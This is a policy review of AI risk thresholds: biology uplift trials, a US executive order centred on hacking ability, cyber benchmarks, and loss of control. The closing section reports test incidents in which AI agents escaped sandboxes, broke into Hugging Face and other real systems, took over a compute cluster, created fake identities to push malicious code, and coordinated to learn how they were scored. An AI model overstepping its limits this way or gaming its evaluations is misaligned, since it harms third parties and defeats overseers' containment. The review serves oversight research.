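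Zhang and colleagues summarise the results across all tests as a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.5 times. The comparison with experts also somewhat favours the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not use the models as well as they could have.

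Novices with AI lost their advantage in one long virology task, scoring 53.4% compared with 58.2% for those without it. The organisers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task, which Zhang and colleagues suspect removed the need to search the literature. Part of AI's benefit in other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right information quickly.

Other studies ask people to write a plan for an attack, which specialists then grade. In 2024, RAND, a policy research organisation, found that the models available then did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. OpenAI ran a trial that year with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to its GPT-4 model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest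 because today's models are far more capable.

Anthropic's planning trials in 2025 found notable uplift, though Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for samples as small as eight to ten people. In 2026 Anthropic reported a study of 33 biologists with doctorates, in which those with AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. None of these trials tested chemical weapons, so the chemical part of the thresholds is based mostly on question sets and expert judgement.

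### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI help with physical laboratory work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

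Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that represented stages of producing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and received training only in laboratory safety and how to use AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on some parts of the work, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was not quite statistically significant. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

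The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The trial's result counts against a large effect. A standard 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had earlier proposed a rise of 10 points as the threshold, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of it. The comparison is imperfect because Righetti's proposal was for science and engineering graduates working for three months.

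### Why the exam scores did not carry over

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. One reason is that beginners without AI have time to catch up during a laboratory task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of novices find a workable plan after weeks of searching the internet, and 95% find one with AI. If only 8% of people with a workable plan can carry it out, the share who complete the task rises from 5.6% to 7.6% with AI. A laboratory trial with 75 people per group would probably not detect that difference, even though a test of planning would show a clear gain.

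Written tests also use questions phrased by experts, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The models also made mistakes. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. One task began with a planning step that could be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main problem.

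But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people followed a plan that could have worked, and 41% of them succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may also have been better in the laboratory.

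Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and that the older models were much worse at handling badly written questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore show more uplift, even if beginners' manual skills are no better.

Researchers disagree about how much protection a lack of practical skill provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people often treat very different skills as one. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but that diagnosing a failure no manual describes takes years of experience. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half the internet group learned to grow cells, a better result than the trial's designers had expected. But very few participants completed all the core tasks, which supports the view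 that the whole process is still hard.

OpenAI is trying to measure some of this missing ability with a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026). The benchmark uses raw experimental data, whereas older tests tend to use tidy charts and images from published papers. GPT-6 Astra did better on it than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though models still have weaknesses. The tasks cover ordinary science, so a high score would show that a model is a good laboratory assistant but not that it could help with a weapon.

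### Which result should decide?

Governments should define a threshold for AI help to novices by what novices can do in a laboratory, because that is closer to the harm than an exam score. But a government can't wait for a laboratory trial each time a company finishes a model. Active Site's trial took a four-person team more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while participants were still working. Money is less of an obstacle, since METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of creating two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million).

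METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests on each model in between. A strong score on written tests would be a reason to prepare safeguards, and the next trial would show whether the score had been a good guide. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded. For those models, a strong written score should probably count for more.

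Even a large laboratory effect would not raise risk by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used before. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own planning trials contributed to the decision. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having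 High capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The Active Site results came out nine months after Anthropic's decision and suggest that models of that generation, including Opus 4, gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory. The precaution may therefore have been unnecessary for those models, but it was still reasonable, because the companies did not have the results at the time and filters take months to build. METR recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly so that developers can find and fix faults in them.

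Filters also block legitimate scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests its Fable 5 model blocked by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to block work that could also be used to cause harm, in areas such as virology and toxicology.

It is hard to tell how well the strictest safeguards work. Nearly 90% of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But they mostly used models that predated Anthropic's stricter measures, and only 11% used Opus 4. The result shows that the earlier safeguards were weak but provides little evidence about the current ones.

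Anthropic released its newest model in November 2026, again as Fable for general use and Mythos for approved users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can therefore restrict a model's risky uses without withholding it from everyone else, but it now has to judge which applicants to trust.

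### Tools that chatbot tests miss

Unlike chatbots, many biological AI models learn from biological data instead of ordinary text. They predict the structure of a protein, for example, or design a new molecule. At a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists, some participants worried that chatbots lower the knowledge barrier for many people, while others focused on specialised tools that could extend what sophisticated attackers can do.

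In a recent experiment described by CSIS, researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. The result suggests that AI could help a skilled team a lot, but the project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and a great deal of laboratory work, so it does not suggest that a novice could do the same.

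A question set for chatbots would not detect this kind of ability, because the tool may be unable to answer a question in English. A trial with beginners would also fail, because they couldn't use the tool. Many of these tools are openly available, so nobody can withdraw them if a later test finds a problem.

*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a December 2026 report for RAND by Berke, Haydon and colleagues, proposes a separate approach for these tools, linking specific hazardous abilities to thresholds and each threshold to particular policy responses. It also recommends steps officials can take before a tool reaches a threshold. In a hypothetical example, if a tool could reliably predict which changes would help a virus escape immunity, its developer would have to check who was using it, and DNA suppliers would update their screening.

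With this "if-then" method, officials don't have to agree on the probability of an attack or the number of deaths. An earlier workshop, summarised in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, recommended it when a full estimate of the risk is impractical. But somebody has to notice when the "if" condition has been met. Berke and colleagues find that no mechanism currently ties safeguards to specific advances of this kind, and a response after a tool's public release may be too late.

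Chatbots could also weaken controls on specialised tools. Some developers try to prevent misuse by publishing only part of the information about a tool. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general-purpose AI agents can reconstruct such a tool from what is public. If they can, keeping the original private offers less protection. Testing only a chatbot's knowledge of biology would miss this risk, because the dangerous step is programming.

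### Has the risk been overstated?

Sceptics have a reasonable case. RAND found no measurable effect in 2024, many experts expected the Active Site trial to find a bigger effect than it did, and nobody has shown that a chatbot enabled a novice to make a biological weapon. Some critics think AI in general is overhyped and distracts officials from more ordinary problems. *Converging Risks* calls this the "mirage" view. Overcautious filters also do harm if they slow work on vaccines or treatments.

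Automation has not yet removed the physical barriers either. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a Chinese laboratory where AI agents plan and run experiments in response to ordinary written requests. Such systems could reduce the skill their users need. But people built this one, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures. Its developers did not test whether a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

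Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. The Active Site results count against the strong form of this claim for novices, because accurate guidance is of limited use to someone who can't follow it or tell it apart from bad advice. The trial excluded people with training, so its results don't show how much models could help them.

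The absence of attacks is weak evidence for the sceptics' view. Righetti estimated that a sufficiently capable model without safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a deliberately caused epidemic nearly sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance is equally likely to have risen to 1.0% or stayed at 0.15%. Three years without such an epidemic should lower the analyst's confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to about 49%.

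There is more evidence of attempted misuse than of successful attacks. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which users hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show that some people seek such help and try to avoid notice, but not that they intended an attack. Someone might hide their location simply because Anthropic does not offer its service there.

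Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Sceptics could accept such triggers too, and the two sides could agree in advance on what would change their minds. One option is to repeat the Active Site trial with current models and enough participants to detect a 10-point rise in the share who finish. If about 7% of the internet group finished, the trial would need roughly 170 people in each group, a little over twice as many as last time.

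## Why did the United States build its capability threshold around hacking?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and decided not to release it to everyone. Eight weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a government threshold only for hacking ability. The order gives no reason for leaving out biological weapons or loss of control. The most likely explanation is that Mythos had made hacking an urgent concern, and that hacking is much easier to test than the other risks. Early access to a model is also especially useful against hacking, because defenders can fix their software before attackers get the same abilities.

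### What Mythos could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in a line of video software code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and wrote many working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw.

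Anthropic limited access to the model because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It planned to offer models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. By October 2026, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

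UK AISI ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI also used simulated networks called cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

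UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance could easily explain the rise from 3 to 6, but the newer version also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither range has active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

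Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good on several tests and its launch had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the same trend. Some comparisons had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, which caused part of the confusion.

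Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 organisations that used it recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they had begun to spend far more on searching. In curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

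By early May, the White House cyber office had met technology and security companies to discuss models like Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Officials considered giving the federal government a formal role in vetting every new model before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a report that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release. The June order came close to that position.

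### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House order contains the threshold. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge and gives them 60 days. They must consult NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, but the order never mentions CAISI.

Clause (a) tells these agencies to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. That phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has reached it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both. Officials share their assessments with developers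 "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to learn how close its model came to the threshold.

Clause (b) asks for a voluntary framework that would let developers do three things. A developer could ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. It could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. It could also work with the government to choose those partners, who are supposed to use their early access to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The arrangement looks a lot like Project Glasswing, except that the government gets the model first and helps choose the partners.

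Clause (c) bars reading Section 3 as authority to require a licence, permit or clearance for new models. The clause limits only Section 3, so the government keeps whatever powers it has under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts.

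The order also uses the label before Section 3, where it directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The threshold therefore marks models that are valuable to defenders as well as dangerous if misused.

### The framework of August 2026

The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, but it had still not published the text in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown at that point. Most of the available details come from people who attended the government's briefings for companies or heard about them.

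Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers models that are closed-source (their developers don't let others download them), state-of-the-art and a national security risk. It doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. "National security risk" is broader than the order's "advanced cyber capabilities" and could include help with biological weapons. However, Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, described the new tests only as measures of hacking ability.

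During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds that the government wants versions as close to launch-ready as possible, and that officials from across the administration will run the review. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results than testing an early one, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems before the planned launch.

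The government began influencing releases before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

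By December the NSA's role appeared to be much larger than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared it to "a secret regulatory regime". The administration had rejected or pulled back several models, according to a summary of that report in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026).

### Four ways to measure hacking ability

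The NSA's benchmark is secret, but public tests show four things it could measure.

| Measure | What testers record | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | How long a task, in expert working time, the model can complete alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed 16-minute tasks 80% of the time | The newest models complete even the longest tasks |
| Finding flaws | Real flaws and false alarms | Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl | The count depends heavily on spending |
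| Building exploits | How far the model gets towards controlling a program with a known flaw | Leading US models gained full control in about 20 of 41 tasks | Someone has already found the flaw |
| Network intrusion | Steps completed in a simulated attack | Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps | Nobody defends the network |

UK AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. If a government set its threshold at eight-hour tasks when the best model could do one-hour tasks, models would need three doublings to reach it, which would take 24 months at the first rate but only about 14 at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

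The measure is now close to its limit. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, even though UK AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), one-fortieth of the allowance on its cyber ranges. Without this cap, the best models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a task length. A threshold in hours would need longer tasks and a specified token budget.

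A threshold for finding flaws would be harder to set. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. Testers could count new flaws in real software, but the same model will probably find more with a $1 million budget than with $10,000. They would also need to count false alarms, because a person has to check each one.

Exploit building gives clearer results because a program either takes control of its target or fails. Network intrusion comes closest to a real attack because the model has to plan and combine many skills. UK AISI is working on simulated networks with active defences. Officials could judge the danger to a bank or a power company much better from a threshold based on these networks than from one based on an undefended network.

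None of these measures would necessarily reveal that a model could break encryption, which depends on advanced mathematics. A government that relied only on ordinary hacking tests could therefore miss one of the most serious cyber risks. Several AI companies have told the NSA that they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, although they have not done it. VandeHei's article, reposted by the LessWrong user interstice (2026), reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work.

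### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026 the British and American testing offices, UK AISI and CAISI, applied two of these measures to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model launched and four days before Moonshot's deadline for making it available to download.

The exploit test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in one component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, previously the best at hacking among open-weight models, which anyone can download. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the leading US models did so in an average of 20 of the 41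 tasks.

Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable US models finished it in 6 and 7.

These are small samples. A result of 0 in 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9% on similar tasks, which is still far below the US models' rate. One success in ten attempts is compatible with anything from 0.3% to 45%, so the test barely shows how often Kimi K3 would complete such an attack. (Both ranges are standard 95% intervals.)

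UK AISI and CAISI also combined results into an overall cyber score. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model with a 50% chance would rise to 91%. Kimi K3's score has wider error bars because it comes only from ExploitBench, while the other models' scores draw on a wider range of tests. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the offices could run.

Whether Kimi K3 passes a threshold would depend on how many successes the threshold requires. Suppose its true chance of finishing the network attack is 10% per attempt. It would pass a threshold of at least one success in ten attempts 65% of the time, but a threshold of at least five less than 0.2% of the time. The lower threshold is more relevant to a poorly defended network, where an attacker can keep trying. Reliability matters more on a well-defended network, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

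The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an ordinary user, the gap between Kimi K3 and the public versions of the US models is therefore probably smaller than the gap in scores.

The offices concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. UK AISI had reached almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April, although Mythos Preview succeeded more often. The August framework reportedly excludes open models, so it would not cover Kimi K3 no matter how well the model scored.

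### Is hacking a unique and acute risk?

Some hacking abilities meet the uniqueness test better than others. Older models could already find many flaws, and Epoch AI cites a start-up's claim that even small open models can recognise several of those that Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is probably easier than finding it in a large program. Building exploits was the clearer advance, so a threshold for unique risk should give it more weight.

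The same ability also helps defenders. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. But a fix protects only those who install it. Suppose that a hospital takes 20 days to install an update, and that criminals need 30 days to write an exploit for the flaw once the update reveals it. The hospital is safe. If AI cuts the criminals' time to 2 days, the hospital is exposed for 18 days, even though the software company did everything right. (The numbers are invented.)

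Giving the hospital the same AI model might not help much. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Jam Kraprayoon points out that many hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams. They would need tools that fit their systems and people who could install them.

Cyberattacks can cause acute harm. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people, though not all of them would necessarily suffer serious harm. The damage from such an attack is usually visible at once and often repairable. A victim of espionage, by contrast, may not notice it for months and cannot take back the stolen information, so a threshold designed around visible damage could give too little weight to espionage.

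### The gravest risk or the easiest to measure?

Biological weapons are arguably a graver risk than hacking because they could kill more people. Officials have not published any comparison that found hacking to be worse. The order came soon after Mythos, and it relied on an agency that already had hacking experts. The break-ins by AI agents during company tests cannot explain the choice because they became public in July and August, after Trump had signed the order.

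Hacking is also much cheaper to test. One attempt at The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's list prices for Mythos Preview. Ten attempts would cost at most $125,000, while Active Site's biology trial cost $1.9 million and took more than a year. A testing office can run the cyber range on every new model and repeat any surprising result within the 30 days.

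It can be sensible to start with the easier risk. A formal threshold needs a test that officials trust and something useful for them to do when a model crosses it. In 30 days, software companies can fix many of the flaws a new model finds, but nobody could develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly. Early access still helps somewhat with biology, because testers can check a model's safeguards, but it does less to prepare the rest of society. These are good reasons to set a cyber threshold first, but they don't justify leaving other risks without one.

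### What the order leaves out

Theo Bearman, a contributor to the commentary by Rosen and O'Brien, objects that future models may be dangerous in ways that a cyber test doesn't detect. When the government decides which models are covered, Bearman wants it to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, as well as the ability to speed up AI research without human help. Otherwise, officials could learn about one of these risks only after it had caused harm.

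The companies' strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both programming and biology, so a cyber threshold will probably cover most of the ones that matter for either. Once the government has access, Section 3 does not limit its tests to hacking. But a specialised tool for designing proteins or viruses might have no hacking ability, in which case the threshold would not cover it.

Defenders of the order can reply that CAISI tests for other risks under its own agreements with developers. The evidence only partly supports this. CAISI still listed a chemistry and biology team in September, and its partnership with Scale produced a chemistry test in October, so the office has probably continued some of this work.

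CAISI's public results don't confirm that it regularly tests new models for these risks. It evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, but testing scientific knowledge doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking, and it was an exception to the halt on publishing assessments that Transformer had reported in June. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

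Even if CAISI tests every new model for biological risks, the order sets no consequence for a worrying result. Such a result doesn't make the model "covered", give the government 30 days of access or start the selection of trusted partners. CAISI can warn the developer and other officials, who then have to decide what to do without an agreed threshold. The government could make it easier to check whether CAISI runs these tests by publishing which risks it tested for in each model. An attacker would learn very little from that list if it left out the results.

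## Should loss of control and automated AI research get the same priority?

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside the control of the people responsible for them, who cannot easily regain it. *Automated AI research* means using AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems. People disagree more about these two entries than about any others on the list, partly because neither fits the usual way of testing a model.

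A hacking or biology test only has to show what a model can do, because the assumed threat is a human attacker who wants to cause harm. Loss of control also depends on what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, on AI agents that intentionally cause harm inside an AI company, therefore covers "motive" and "opportunity" as well as "means".

A tendency is harder to test for than an ability. A single success shows that a model can break into a system, but a tendency is a rate, and even a very low rate can matter. Suppose an agent does something dangerous and unrequested in 1 task out of 10,000. A trial of 300 tasks has only a 3% chance of showing this even once, but a company that runs a million tasks should expect about 100 such events.

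Automated AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, though it is not itself a harm. If it cut the doubling time of an ability from four months to two, and testing and safeguards still took six months, the alert level would have to fall from 35% of the threshold to 12.5%. Many more harmless models would trigger the alert.

### What the agents did in 2026

In December 2025 the UK government announced that no model in UK AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Within eight months, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had all reported agents that attacked real targets during tests.

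The largest incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, in an environment it meant to be isolated. According to Paubox (2026), the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which they had identified as a likely source of information about the test. The Institute for Progress adds in its 2026 report on research automation that the models had also taken over one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

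METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

Agents had first got onto the internet from OpenAI earlier, in May, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). Its description is not neutral, because it argues for much more urgency about AI risk, but Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, also describes activity in May. OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki, used it to collaborate on tasks and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did.

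Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models access to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It called this behaviour misaligned but did not find that the models had tried to hide it.

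A similar mistake occurred at Irregular, an outside company testing OpenAI's models. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and a misconfiguration gave the model internet access, so the model broke into the real site. OpenAI attributes the break-in to the misconfiguration and a basic weakness in the website, not to a sophisticated escape.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of any of these events. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to test the models' full capabilities. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers. Staff stopped every run within an hour and later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

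In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it thought harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

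The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, having tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed how it designed them. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that in December the institute was publishing results from its hardest cyber range, which OpenAI's latest Astra models had already beaten.

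### Loss of control, hacking or poor test security?

The security expert Bruce Schneier favours the last of these descriptions. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), he distinguishes "genie" events from "rogue" ones. Presumably, an AI in a genie event carries out a request in a way the user did not want, while an AI in a rogue event pursues aims of its own. Schneier sees a growing number of genie events and thinks better security at the companies is the main remedy. He rejects the theory that the companies stage such incidents for publicity.

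Moody also objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it unhelpfully treats software as a person. A US Senate subcommittee used the word in the title of a September hearing on AI agent attacks. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026)). Such information matters because summaries blur the differences between the cases. Moody counts the British incident among those in which agents evaded containment, but CyberScoop points out that no model escaped there, since the testers had intended to allow internet access.

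Poor test security clearly explains how the agents got the opportunity. It doesn't fully explain why some models used it. UK AISI's runs make a rough comparison possible, because several models worked under broadly similar conditions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

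If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But that figure assumes independent runs, and later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The tasks also contributed to this behaviour. In some runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when the instructions were correct, and UK AISI still can't say how far the agents treated the exercise as fiction.

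Better evidence of a tendency comes from tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designed to look for it. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A locked-down test environment would prevent such a model from doing real damage but would not remove the tendency, and customers may later give it internet access for ordinary work.

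Whether the incidents count as loss of control depends mostly on how quickly people could stop them. UK AISI regained control within an hour of noticing the problem, so its incident fits only the first half of the definition. OpenAI's incident comes closer to meeting the full definition. If the agents really were active outside their limits from May to July, the company either did not know or failed to stop them for about two months. The incidents were also cyber incidents, since hacking ability determined how much the agents could do. A government that classifies them only as cyber incidents will test whether the next model is better at hacking but may not test whether it attacks people without being asked.

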